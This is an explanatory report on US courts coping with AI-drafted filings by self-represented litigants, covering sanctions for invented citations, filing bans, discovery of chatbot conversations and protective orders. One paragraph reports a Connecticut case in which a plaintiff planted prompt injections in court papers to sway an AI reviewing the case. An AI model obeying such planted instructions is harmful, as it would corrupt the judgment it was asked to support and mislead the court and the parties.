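Scott Varholak, the chief magistrate judge of Colorado's federal court, said on 2 December 2026 that he had never sanctioned a litigant for invented citations in an AI-generated filing. He called it "a fine line", explaining that people without lawyers lack a lawyer's research tools and that he finds it hard to penalize them for making the best case they can (The Denver Focal, *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings*, 2026). His colleague Starnella sanctioned the Hanson plaintiffs, so the response can differ even within one courthouse.

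Others blame the chatbots. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whom Willison quotes on a technology blog, calls it "a scandal" that these tools have "betrayed" so many people who cannot afford a lawyer. Brownfield was fined even though he had paid $1,800, more than three times the fine, for a course on AI hallucinations and ethics.

Varholak's point about research tools is stronger when a layperson has misread a real decision than when a cited case does not exist, since anyone can check for free whether a case exists.

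Judges also have reason to be firm, because false citations waste other people's time. If each of the 30 errors in Obi's two filings took ten minutes to expose, finding them all would take five hours, and the defendants would still have to check her genuine citations. In small cases, checking can cost more than the amount in dispute. A fluent brief can also mislead a busy reader. Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge in Brooklyn, has described reading one that "seemed to make a lot of sense" until she found that its cases did not exist.

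Some judges fine people only after a warning, as happened to Kimmel and the Jarruses. Kendall fined Obi only after overlooking her earlier errors. Some people repeat the mistake even after a penalty. Mealey's reports in *Judge Strikes 4 Filings After Repeated Errors, ‘Factitious Citations’* (2026) that in July 2026 a Michigan judge struck four filings by litigants who had already been warned and sanctioned. Such cases do not show how often warnings work, because people who heed them do not appear in later orders.

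### What the appeals courts have held

None of the appeals courts in these cases has exempted people without lawyers from the duty to check their citations. The courts have differed mainly over what should happen when someone fails to check them.

The Seventh Circuit's ruling in *Jones* gives the most guidance. At least one party has no lawyer in about 60% of the court's recent cases, and the judges wrote that these people generally "do their best with the resources available to them". They did not sanction Jones, because they had no reason to think that he had knowingly misquoted the cases or could have checked them. They also noted that they had never given people without lawyers guidance on AI. But they warned that they would not tolerate errors that an unrepresented person "reasonably knows or should know exist".

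Kendall's court is in the Seventh Circuit, so *Jones* was binding on her, but she didn't cite it in her discussion of Rule 11 when she fined Allen seven weeks after that decision. The two rulings do not necessarily conflict, because Jones had attributed false quotations to real cases, while Kendall found that Allen's cases did not exist, and Allen had a record of misconduct. Still, *Jones* treats a layperson's ignorance as a reason for leniency, and Kendall wrote that ignorance was no excuse.

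The Tenth Circuit has been stricter. In December 2025 it ruled against a woman named Moore, who had sued the Oklahoma city that employed her and cited 11 fictitious cases on appeal. The judges dismissed her appeal "in the alternative" as a sanction, meaning she would have lost anyway, according to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*. The court also ordered that in any future filing there, she must state under penalty of perjury whether she used AI and verify that her cases exist (Tenth Circuit, 2025). That decision and the one in Dodds's case are not binding precedent. In November 2026 the court adopted a rule that requires a human to review any filing prepared with AI, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026).

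In *Williamson v. TransUnion LLC* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of Williamson's suit, but apparently because he had abandoned his arguments against the dismissal. The ruling is therefore weak support for dismissing a layperson's case over invented citations.

### What Charlotin's database can measure

Self-represented people account for most of the known cases. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* found in spring 2026 that they were responsible for 804 of the 1,353 cases (59%) in Charlotin's database. That seems to be the latest published figure for their share, but the database had grown to 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

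These numbers do not measure how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations. Charlotin's database lists only decisions in which a court dealt with AI-invented material. It does not cover the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations, he says in a statement reprinted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. It therefore omits false citations that nobody notices and those that a judge notices but does not mention. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. Readers send in many of the cases, so some of the growth may come from the database becoming better known.

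The database cannot show whether laypeople make mistakes more often than lawyers, because nobody knows how many court papers each group has written with AI. For example, if judges caught false citations in 60 of 6,000 AI-assisted papers filed by laypeople and 40 of 2,000 filed by lawyers, laypeople would account for most of the list, but their rate would be 1%, compared with 2% for lawyers.

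## Stopping excessive and repeated filings

A person can overwhelm a court with filings even if every case they cite is real. A chatbot can produce a motion in a minute or two, but the judge, the clerk's staff and the other side may need hours to deal with it. In a Nevada civil rights suit in May 2025, one defendant complained of being "forced to argue with the synthetic mind of a computer", according to Mealey's in *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration*. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, an account from the defense side, describes filings polished enough to need a full answer but so muddled that the answer takes a long time to write.

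Courts have long had ways to limit what one person can file, but they developed these methods when producing hundreds of pages took months of work.

### Donald Sauve's two lawsuits

Donald Sauve, the Minnesota man whose papers Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz ordered shredded, was 69 when he sued over his divorce. Three months after the court dismissed his handwritten complaint, he sued again with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. The new complaint was neatly typed and came with 50 other filings, according to The Decoder. One of them was a "Case Law Synthesis", a collection of decisions he thought supported him. Court staff had to label every filing and enter it in the public docket, and someone had to read them all before Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling.

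Schiltz also ordered that any future filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice". He reasoned that a plaintiff cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to search them for a claim. Judges have told lawyers much the same, as when the Seventh Circuit wrote in *United States v. Dunkel* (1991) that judges "are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in briefs".

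The published accounts leave it unclear whether the order covers only papers in the closed case or new lawsuits as well. The Decoder writes of "any future filings" and TechSpot of "any further filings". Schiltz's reason fits the narrower reading better, because it concerns the volume of supporting documents, not repeated suits. If the order does cover new lawsuits, it works as a pre-filing injunction, which appeals courts allow only under strict conditions.

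Sauve does not seem discouraged. *Tuesday Talk: Will AI Overwhelm The Legal System?*, a post on the lawyer's blog Simple Justice, quotes him telling the New York Times that AI had given him "the only path forward". He was living in his car at the time. He plans to use AI to produce "SCOTUS-grade" filings, meaning ones fit for the Supreme Court.

### From page limits to filing bans

The mildest limits apply to all litigants. Many courts cap the length of briefs, but they seldom cap complaints. For complaints, judges rely on Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires "a short and plain statement" of the claim. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota faulted a complaint of more than 120 pages as "a sprawling, meandering pleading". The plaintiff may not have used AI, but chatbots make it easy to produce a complaint that long. They also make page limits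 easier to meet, since a litigant can use one to shorten a 120-page draft to ten pages.

A judge can also bar a party from filing a new motion until the court has ruled on the last one, which keeps motions from piling up. Such an order needs an exception for urgent requests, such as more time to meet a deadline. Published examples aimed at AI users are hard to find. In *In re Tyler* (1988), the Eighth Circuit let a Nebraska court limit a prolific plaintiff to one new lawsuit a month. The Eighth Circuit's decisions also bind federal judges in Minnesota.

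A limit on motions can hurt someone with a good case. Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to help write many motions and objections in a cross-border custody dispute that began in a federal court in Brooklyn. Neither he nor his ex-wife had a lawyer. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, where Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave him a win in December 2025 by denying an emergency request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). Her brief order did not judge his motions, but the number he filed did not show whether he deserved to win.

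Judges strike papers that exceed the fixed number of briefs each side normally gets on a motion, as well as papers with false citations. Patexia's *Sgromo v. Target Brands Inc*, a docket from before chatbots, shows that the Minnesota court struck a plaintiff's "Final Argument" and a declaration in August 2020 and restricted further filings by both sides. A stricken paper usually stays in the electronic record, so an appeals court can still see what the judge refused to consider.

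Some orders restrict how a person drafts filings. In October 2025 a federal judge in Arizona granted a man a fee waiver but told him to write any amended complaint himself, without AI. His original complaint, apparently written by ChatGPT, listed statutes and legal authorities but alleged no facts, according to Mealey's in *Judge: Pro Se Plaintiff May Not Use AI In Drafting Amended Complaint* (2025). The order suits the problem, since only he knew what had happened to him. But it also denies him a tool that could have helped him organize those facts, and the judge has no reliable way to check whether he obeyed.

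A judge can revoke a litigant's access to electronic filing, which lets people submit documents from home at any hour. In August 2026 a judge in Milford, Connecticut, apparently in a state court, did so after finding prompt injections in a self-represented plaintiff's papers. These are instructions planted in a document for any AI that reads it, and at least one was meant to influence how an AI reviewing the case would rule, according to Mealey's in *Judge Strips Pro Se Plaintiff Of Electronic Filing After AI Prompt Injections* (2026).

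In that case, the loss of electronic filing access was a penalty for misconduct. It is less useful for reducing the volume of filings. Printing and postage slow a litigant down a little, but the clerk's staff must then scan every page. Many people without lawyers also don't have electronic filing access in the first place.

After judgment, a judge can bar further filings in the case. Only a few kinds of filing still matter by then, chiefly a notice of appeal and motions to change or reopen the judgment, so barring all others does the litigant little harm. On the narrower reading, Schiltz's order bars only those other filings, but the published accounts mention no exceptions.

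The strictest measure is an order that restricts new lawsuits. AI misuse contributed to such an order in the Ohio disability benefits case, but most of the recent injunctions concern people who kept suing over the same grievance, whether or not they used AI.

### When a judge can make someone ask permission to sue

A person under a pre-filing injunction can usually still sue, but must first send the proposed complaint to a judge, who decides whether the clerk may file it. Federal judges issue these injunctions under their inherent authority and the All Writs Act.

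In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), the Ninth Circuit set out a widely cited test with four requirements.

1. Notice. The person must get a warning and a chance to object before the order takes effect.
2. An adequate record. The judge must list the cases and motions that justify the order.
3. Findings. The judge must explain what makes those filings frivolous or harassing.
4. Narrow terms. The order may cover only the kind of filing that the person has abused.

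The order in De Long's own case did not meet the test, and the Ninth Circuit set it aside. In *Molski v. Evergreen Dynasty* (2007), the court upheld an order against a man who had filed about 400 disability-access suits. The trial judge had found that he made up injuries to press businesses into settling, and the number of suits alone would not have been enough. The order covered only disability-access suits in one federal district, which he could still file with permission.

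*Cromer v. Kraft Foods* (2004) is closer to Sauve's situation. Cromer, who had no lawyer, had filed repeated meritless motions in a single dispute with his former employer. The trial judge barred him from filing anything more in that case and from starting any other case without permission. The Fourth Circuit threw out the injunction, partly because he had received no proper warning and nothing in his record justified restricting unrelated suits.

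Other circuits phrase the test differently. The Second Circuit, in *Safir v. United States Lines* (1986), also asks whether the person sincerely expects to win and whether a milder sanction would work. *Procup v. Strickland* (1986) involved a Florida prisoner who had filed well over 100 suits. The trial court had forbidden him to sue except through a lawyer. The Eleventh Circuit held that this went too far, even for him, because he might never find a lawyer willing to take his case. It sent the case back and listed milder options, including page limits.

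Minnesota's federal court issued an injunction in *Rued v. Hudson* (2025). Three members of the Rued family wanted to undo a state court's custody decision and had repeatedly filed related federal suits, according to Midpage's summary of the case. The Rooker-Feldman doctrine blocked them because it allows no federal court except the Supreme Court to review a state court's judgment. In a companion case, *Rued v. Jayswal* (2025), the 26 defendants included a federal trial judge and three Eighth Circuit judges.

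On 11 March 2025 Judge John Tunheim ordered the Rueds to get approval from a federal judge in Minnesota, apparently before filing anything more, but did not fine them. Some defendants had asked for sanctions, and that request would have given the family a chance to respond before he ruled. Four weeks later the Eighth Circuit upheld the judgments without an opinion, according to papers filed at the U.S. Supreme Court.

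The order did not end the litigation. A trial court's injunction does not control what people file in a higher court, and in April 2026 *Petition for Writ of Prohibition* (Rued, Rued and Rued, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the dismissals rested on "demonstrable fraud by the district court".

Injunctions also take work. In *Fredin v. Middlecamp* (2020), a Minnesota judge wrote a 33-page order to declare a plaintiff a vexatious litigant and rule on two related motions. After an injunction is issued, someone still has to read each request for permission to file. The Seventh Circuit reduced this work in *Alexander v. United States* (1997). If its judges don't act on a restricted person's request within 30 days, the court treats it as denied.

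### The test applied to Sauve

If the shredding order covers new lawsuits, the first requirement is a problem. The published accounts mention no warning before the order. Sauve learned from the first dismissal that the court had no power over his dispute, but that did not warn him that he could lose the right to file if he tried again. Schiltz could have met the requirement by describing the restriction he had in mind and giving Sauve two or three weeks to object.

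A record would be easy to assemble. It would list two complaints and 50 other filings, with a line on the contents of each.

The findings would be harder to support. A court can reasonably call it harassment when someone sues the same people again after losing, and 50 added papers make the harassment worse. But two lawsuits are very few for an injunction. In *Ringgold-Lockhart v. County of Los Angeles* (2014), the Ninth Circuit doubted that a litigant's motions in only two cases could ever justify one. Schiltz's own court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, has allowed more. According to a 2025 decision there, a man named Menze brought five suits over what a later judge called the same basic issue. Schiltz dismissed the fourth in January 2025, and Menze was able to file the fifth ten weeks later.

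Chatbots gave Sauve a lot of legal research that seemed to support his claim, so he may sincerely have expected to win, which counts in his favor under *Safir*. But he could also use them to produce another 50 papers within days, so waiting for a third or fourth lawsuit burdens the court more than it used to. Appeals courts developed their sense of how many suits are too many before that was possible, and a judge could fairly ask them to give more weight to the number of pages.

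A ban on all future filings would also fail the requirement that the order be narrow. A suitable order would cover only suits over the divorce against his ex-wife, her lawyer and the state judge, and it would let him ask permission to file more. If a city towed and sold the car he lives in without telling him, he might have a sound constitutional claim unrelated to his divorce, but a clerk enforcing the ban would discard it.

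The broad version would therefore probably be overturned on appeal. The narrow version is more likely to be upheld, because judges have wide discretion over the papers in a case they have already decided, but shredding raises other difficulties.

### What happens when the clerk shreds a paper

Under Rule 5(d)(4), a clerk may not refuse a paper "solely because" its form breaks the federal or local rules. Taken literally, this does not forbid Schiltz's order, because a judge made the decision and he objected to the amount of material rather than its form. The committee that drafted the provision in 1991 wanted judges, not clerks, to enforce the rules on form. It worried that a clerk who refused a paper could make the filer miss a deadline.

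Once the order is in force, a mail room employee will have to identify Sauve's papers and destroy them without a judge seeing them. If one of them is a notice of appeal, he could lose his chance to appeal. He has 30 days from the judgment to file the notice, and he must file it with the trial court, the same office that has instructions to shred his mail. Because he gets no "additional notice", he may learn that his notice of appeal was destroyed only after the 30 days are over. He could argue that the clerk received it in time, but he would have no docket entry to prove it.

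In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment right to petition the government does not cover baseless litigation. But someone still has to read a filing to know that it is baseless. The Seventh Circuit nearly gave up that review in *Support Systems International v. Mack* (1995), when it told every federal clerk in its three states to return Mack's civil papers unfiled until he paid the sanctions he owed. Because the papers were returned, Mack knew that the court had not accepted them. The order also exempted criminal cases and petitions against unlawful imprisonment, and it let him ask for relief after two years.

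Destroying the papers also makes an appeal harder to decide. The record on appeal consists mainly of the papers filed in the trial court, the docket entries and any transcripts. If Sauve argued that the court had shredded a sound motion to reopen his case, the appeals judges could not read the motion. They would have to take his word for what it contained or ignore the argument. Such an order could therefore be hard to defend even if every page he sent was worthless.

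Keeping the papers would take only a few minutes per envelope. Many courts already scan paper filings and discard the originals, so the staff could scan Sauve's into a separate file and check them only for a notice of appeal or a request to reopen the case. The judge could add that nobody has to respond to anything in that file unless the court asks. This would spare the defendants nearly all of the expense and leave an appeals court something to review.

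Simple Justice, a lawyer's blog, argues that reading only a litigant's main papers and shredding the rest is unfair because some people have a legitimate claim. It also complains that other cases wait while judges work through AI-written filings, and suggests that a motion that normally takes a week could be put off for a month or even a year. People in those other cases also have a right of access to the courts, which is the best argument for strict limits on someone like Sauve. That argument supports refusing to read his extra papers, but not destroying them.

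### The "existential threat" and first-time filers

Schiltz was describing the wider trend, not only Sauve, when he wrote of "an existential threat to the federal courts". Federal trial courts receive about 300,000 civil suits a year and the appeals courts another 42,000 cases, and roughly a third of the total comes from people without lawyers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. That third includes prisoners, who have always filed many cases. Schiltz's alarm is reasonable as a prediction, because if a growing number of people outside prison can each produce 50 papers in an afternoon, a court that must read everything will eventually have no time for anything else.

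His order is a poor match for it, though. Filing bans work on people with a history of abuse, but most of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged for AI text came from apparent newcomers. If courts across the country barred 200 people who would otherwise have filed five lawsuits a year each, they would prevent 1,000 cases a year, or about 2% of the non-prisoner pro se filings in fiscal year 2025. That would be a relief to the people those 200 keep suing, but it would barely reduce the courts' caseload.

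Congress has set an automatic limit for prisoners. Since 1996, a prisoner with three earlier cases or appeals dismissed as frivolous, malicious or without a valid claim generally cannot get another fee waiver, unless he is in imminent danger of serious physical injury. Extending this "three strikes" rule to everyone would spare judges the work of writing injunctions. But it would stop few of the new filings, because a first-time plaintiff has no strikes and most of the additional plaintiffs pay the filing fee anyway.

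Limits on filings within a single case can reach a first-time filer if the court announces them early. In October 2025, Sauve's court published a *GenAI FAQ* that explains what generative AI is and how some litigants use it for research and first drafts. A similar notice could also include the number of pages a judge will read.

A court could, for example, accept a complaint with no more than 25 pages of attachments and require permission for more. The warehouse worker could attach her request for Sundays off, her supervisor's reply and her dismissal letter and stay well within the limit. Sauve would have had to choose which of his 50 papers mattered, and if he had asked for permission to file the rest, Schiltz could have refused in one sentence. The limit should also apply to lawyers, since they have chatbots too, and it should allow for cases that depend on long documents, such as a contract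 or a medical file.

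## Ruling on chatbot records and correcting chatbot advice

People who prepare a lawsuit with a chatbot leave a written record, including doubts they would not put in a filing. Suppose the warehouse worker asked ChatGPT whether having been late eleven times would ruin her case. If her employer's lawyers ask for that conversation and she refuses, a judge has to decide whether she must hand it over.

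### Privilege and work product

During discovery, each side can demand documents that are relevant, not legally protected, and worth the cost of producing. The worker would normally have 30 days to respond. If she objects and her employer asks the court to order her to hand over her chatbot conversations, she has to show that a legal protection covers them. The judge can read them privately before ruling.

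The best-known protection, attorney-client privilege, covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't apply to the worker because she has no lawyer, but some people in her position claim it anyway. In January 2026, Littiece Jones, who sued Delta Air Lines in Michigan, had ChatGPT open during her deposition, a session of questioning under oath. When the questioner asked whether she was entering information into it, she claimed attorney-client privilege. According to Charlotin, who also keeps a database of rulings on access to AI conversations, the court rejected her claim and told her to answer without help from AI or another person.

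Work product protection covers documents that someone prepares for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court established it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) so that lawyers could prepare a case without their opponents seeing their work. Since 1970, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) has expressly covered material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, so people who represent themselves can claim the protection.

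A litigant without a lawyer may have to know to ask for work product protection. McGuireWoods' *Pro Se Litigant Misses Work Product Argument* describes a dentist who sued his landlord and tried to keep his communications with his staff private. A federal court in California rejected his claim of attorney-client privilege in January 2026, and he apparently never mentioned work product. Judges who supply the right legal label for a poorly drafted complaint could also do so when a litigant objects to disclosure on the wrong grounds.

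The protection covers documents but not the underlying facts, so the employer can still ask the worker under oath how often she was late. It also covers only what she prepared with a lawsuit in mind. If she complained to ChatGPT about her supervisor months before she thought of suing, the employer could probably obtain that conversation. An opponent can obtain even protected material by showing that it substantially needs the material and has no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

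### Three rulings in seven weeks

In the Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (Patti, 2026), Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment dispute after her lawyers withdrew. The defendants asked for all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request on 10 February. The defendants had filed their motion 18 days after discovery closed, and he found that the information was at best barely relevant and not worth the burden.

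Patti added that the work product rule would protect the material anyway. The defendants argued that Warner had given up this protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT. Patti replied that people lose it only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and that chatbots "are tools, not persons". In the same order, he also protected the company's preparation by denying Warner access to two of its internal investigation reports.

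That same day in New York, Jed Rakoff, a district judge, ruled the other way in a criminal case. He gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a businessman, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Heppner had lawyers, but he had used Claude on his own initiative to outline possible defenses and then gave his lawyers the results.

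Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. The privacy policy of Anthropic, Claude's developer, allowed the company to train its models on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner's lawyers had also not directed him to use Claude. If they had, it might have counted as something like their assistant. Sharing the documents with his lawyers later could not make the documents privileged. Rakoff also rejected work-product protection, which in his view exists to protect lawyers' thinking, because the documents neither came from Heppner's lawyers nor reflected their strategy.

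In the Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Braswell, 2026), Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, sued his former employer for discrimination. V2X wanted to know which AI tool he was using to check whether its confidential files were safe. Morgan replied that his choice of tool was work product.

On 30 March Braswell held that Rule 26(b)(3) can protect a self-represented person's use of AI. She relied on the rule's text and on earlier decisions that had protected such people's diaries and notes. She reasoned that a third party's access to the conversations did not remove the protection, since nearly all electronic communication passes through an outside provider's systems and having a Gmail account does not forfeit all privacy. But Morgan had not shown how naming a tool would reveal his strategy, so she gave him ten days to name every AI platform he had used with the company's confidential information.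 Her order opens with a short summary addressed to him in plain language.

| | Warner | Heppner | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Civil | Criminal | Civil |
| Lawyer | None at the time of the ruling | Yes, but not involved in the AI use | None |
| What the other side wanted | All records of AI use | Documents seized in a search | Name of the AI tool |
| Result | Nothing disclosed | No protection | Protection in principle, but tool named |

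### What explains the split

The rulings differ mostly because Heppner had lawyers and Morgan did not. Heppner's documents recorded his own thinking, not that of the lawyers defending him. Someone like Morgan is "simultaneously the party and the advocate", as Braswell put it when she distinguished the two cases. A judge could therefore accept Rakoff's view that the doctrine protects an advocate's thinking and still protect the warehouse worker.

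The difference between civil and criminal cases explains less than it seems to. The civil rule expressly protects a party's own material, but the criminal rules also exempt a defendant's own reports from discovery. Heppner tried to use that exemption, but Rakoff found that it did not apply because the FBI had seized the documents with a warrant instead of requesting them in discovery. Rakoff also disagreed with a 2021 civil ruling by a magistrate judge of his own court that had protected a plaintiff's communications without proof that a lawyer had directed the work. His reasoning could therefore apply in a civil case in which someone has a lawyer but consults a chatbot on their own. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls his rejection of work-product protection surprising.

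Braswell accepted that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all collect users' data, so the choice of chatbot does not explain the split. She and Rakoff disagree about how much privacy a user can expect. This matters mainly for attorney-client privilege, which a client usually loses by sharing the communication with any outsider. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an article that defends Rakoff's view of privilege, describes Heppner as having waived both privilege and work-product protection by using Claude. But Rakoff held that Heppner never had work-product protection.

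Both rulings in favor of self-represented people are weaker precedents than they look. Patti could have denied the motion just because it was late. V2X had asked Braswell only to order disclosure of a tool's name, so she did not have to decide whether Morgan's conversations were protected. She also read the rule as giving its strongest protection, which covers opinions and legal theories, only to lawyers and other representatives. On that reading, an employer with a substantial need might obtain a self-represented worker's legal reasoning more easily than a lawyer's.

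Some judges wonder whether conversations with a chatbot deserve their own legal protection. William Garfinkel, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut, told Kim that there is a good argument for "some protection". People confide in chatbots, and Braswell noted that many of these products invite candid disclosure and simulate empathy. Rakoff argues that every recognized privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional whom regulators can discipline. For a self-represented person in a civil case, work-product protection already covers most of what a new privilege would protect, except conversations from before she expected to sue.

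### The cases since March

Most later rulings have followed Braswell. A New Mexico federal court adopted her reasoning in April in *Tym v. Cerno*, but "at this time and for this case only", according to *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a survey of the cases by the law firm Baker Donelson. In a Texas dispute between two car businesses, the judge privately read one side's ChatGPT conversations and protected most of them under Texas's rule.

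Opponents have also sought chatbot records directly from the company that stores them. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state case, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers in a self-represented defendant's account. Lewis Brisbois' *Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* (2026) reports that the judge blocked the subpoena in June, following Braswell, but warned the defendant that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and could bring sanctions. Protecting records held by the litigant would do little if an opponent could get the same records from the company.

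Expert witnesses do not get the same protection. In a Connecticut pollution case, an environmental group's expert used an OpenAI model to pick out relevant documents. A magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts, and a district judge upheld that order in November 2026, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The district judge reasoned that the prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinions because they helped determine what she read.

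Baker Donelson found that no appeals court had reviewed the rulings on parties' chatbot conversations by the summer of 2026, and none seems to have done so by early December. One reason is that a party ordered to hand over privileged material must generally wait until final judgment to appeal, as the Supreme Court held in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* (2009). Most civil cases settle or end for other reasons before then.

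People who had a lawyer for only part of a case face the most uncertainty until an appeals court rules. *AI Discovery After Heppner* (Gregg and Clinton, 2026) describes the law as unsettled for parties with lawyers. Warner had lawyers before she represented herself, and Patti did not distinguish between the two periods. A judge who followed Rakoff might protect only the chatbot conversations she had after her lawyers left.

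### Keeping confidential files out of public chatbots

A chatbot conversation can also contain the other side's confidential information. Companies often hand over personnel files or trade secrets only under a protective order, which limits who may see them and how the recipient may use them. Rule 11 does not apply to discovery, as the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law notes, so a court's general warning about AI in filings may do little to protect this material.

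In Morgan's case, Braswell wrote a new clause for the protective order that bars both parties from putting confidential information into an AI system without a contract that protects it. The contract must forbid the provider to train on the information, and to disclose it unless the service requires disclosure. It must also let the user have the information deleted, and the user must keep written proof of these terms.

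She rejected both sides' drafts. Morgan's draft allowed any "secure, closed-circuit environment". She thought this addressed the risk from hackers but not what the AI company might do with the data. V2X's draft seemed tailored to its own contracts with AI providers.

A federal court in Kansas had gone further five days earlier. According to Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery*, the order in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* bars the use of publicly accessible AI tools on any document exchanged in discovery, even if it is not confidential. The judge found that nobody can practically retrieve data once a model has trained on it. The judge also expected companies to produce less and black out more if their opponents could upload everything.

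These orders protect people who have no say in the lawsuit, such as the colleagues whose personnel files the warehouse worker would receive. But the orders also take away help that she may be unable to replace. Suppose her employer produces 4,000 pages of schedules, emails and personnel records and marks all of them confidential. Its lawyers can search them with a licensed AI system that meets the orders' conditions. Without such a system, she would need more than 130 hours to read them at two minutes a page.

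Braswell acknowledged that her clause excludes "most, if not all, mainstream low-to-no-cost AI" and disadvantages people without lawyers. She let Morgan use chatbots for anything that didn't involve uploading confidential information, and strongly cautioned both sides against marking too much as confidential. The warehouse worker could still ask a chatbot what patterns to look for in a shift schedule. The broader Kansas order would bar her from uploading even her employer's non-confidential attendance policy if she had received it in discovery.

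A judge could also reduce the cost by making an employer that insists on such a clause pay for an AI account that satisfies it, since Rule 26(c) allows a protective order to allocate expenses. Braswell's order did not do this.

The clauses are also easy to misunderstand. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, another Kansas case, the protective order required anyone using AI on confidential files to first certify certain safeguards in writing. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark dispute, gave OpenAI's Codex program access to a folder containing Airbnb's files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert's report. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled on 2 December that he had violated the order. People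 who think of uploading as dragging a file into a chat window could easily make the same mistake, so such orders should explicitly cover letting an AI program open a file.

### The $700,000 demand

Judges also encounter chatbot advice in settlement talks, which magistrate judges often lead. The judge typically meets each side separately, hears its view of the case and carries offers back and forth. If one side badly misjudges what the case is worth, the talks will probably fail.

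Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim that people without lawyers often get bad advice from ChatGPT about the value of their cases. "It's like Dr. Google went to law school," she said. One plaintiff, who had slipped and fallen in a store, demanded $700,000. Goddard asked where the number came from and whether the plaintiff had used ChatGPT. The plaintiff answered, "Well …" Goddard explained the law, showed the plaintiff why the figure was wrong and suggested a lower one.

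To value a case, a lawyer multiplies the likely award by the chance of winning and subtracts the cost of litigating. Suppose local juries award about $60,000 for such an injury and the plaintiff has a 40% chance of proving that the store was at fault. The claim is then worth about $24,000 before costs. A chatbot given only the plaintiff's account may produce a figure that assumes the store was at fault or that relies on a few widely reported verdicts.

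Goddard's correction probably helped both sides. A plaintiff who holds out for $700,000 may turn down a fair offer and end up with nothing, while the store pays for a trial. An insurer's pending suit may help decide whether OpenAI is responsible for ChatGPT's legal advice, but it will not help judges facing unrealistic demands now.

This kind of help can still strain a judge's neutrality. Explaining which losses the law compensates is much like explaining procedure, which judges do routinely. Suggesting an amount is closer to what a lawyer does for a client, and the Supreme Court said in *Pliler v. Ford* (2004) that judges need not act as "counsel or paralegal" for people without lawyers. Suggesting one is easier to defend in settlement talks, where both sides expect the judge to be frank and neither has to accept the number. But a plaintiff without a lawyer may mistake the judge's figure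 for a ruling.

The problem is greater if the same judge will later decide the case. A judge who has told the plaintiff that her claim is worth $24,000 may find it hard to look at the evidence afresh, and the plaintiff may doubt that the judge can. Many courts therefore assign settlement talks to a judge who will not rule on the merits.

Judges have a harder time correcting chatbot advice to settle for too little. If ChatGPT had told the plaintiff to accept $5,000, correcting the advice would have cost the store money, and its lawyers could fairly object that the judge was working for the other side. But a judge who corrects only the demands that are too high helps defendants every time. One solution is to give both sides the same information, such as the range of recent local awards for similar injuries, and let them choose their own numbers. Some federal courts also appoint volunteer lawyers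 just for settlement talks, who don't have to be neutral and can tell the plaintiff what to accept.

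## Finding more capacity

Screening complaints, checking citations and correcting chatbot advice take hours of a court's time. Shah and Levy end their study with three proposals for coping with the extra work. Judges could get more freedom to use AI. Courts could send more simple cases to magistrate judges, lower courts or special triage procedures. If the lower courts are already too busy, Congress could create a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. These changes would take from months to many years, but a court can reassign its own staff almost immediately.

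### Staff attorneys

How much reassignment would help depends on what the staff do now. In March 2026, U.S. Courts advertised for clerks in Pittsburgh to work mainly on prisoners' cases and cases with fee-waiver applications. Most of the additional plaintiffs are not in prison and paid the filing fee, so their complaints fall outside those clerks' main work. U.S. Courts' *Pro Se Staff Attorney Job in Wilmington, DE* (2026) describes a broader job that includes the initial screening of non-prisoner cases and drafting opinions and orders for the judges.

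A court could have a staff attorney read every pro se complaint within a week of filing, whether or not the plaintiff paid the filing fee. The judge could then tell the plaintiff what was missing before the defendant had to pay lawyers to point it out.

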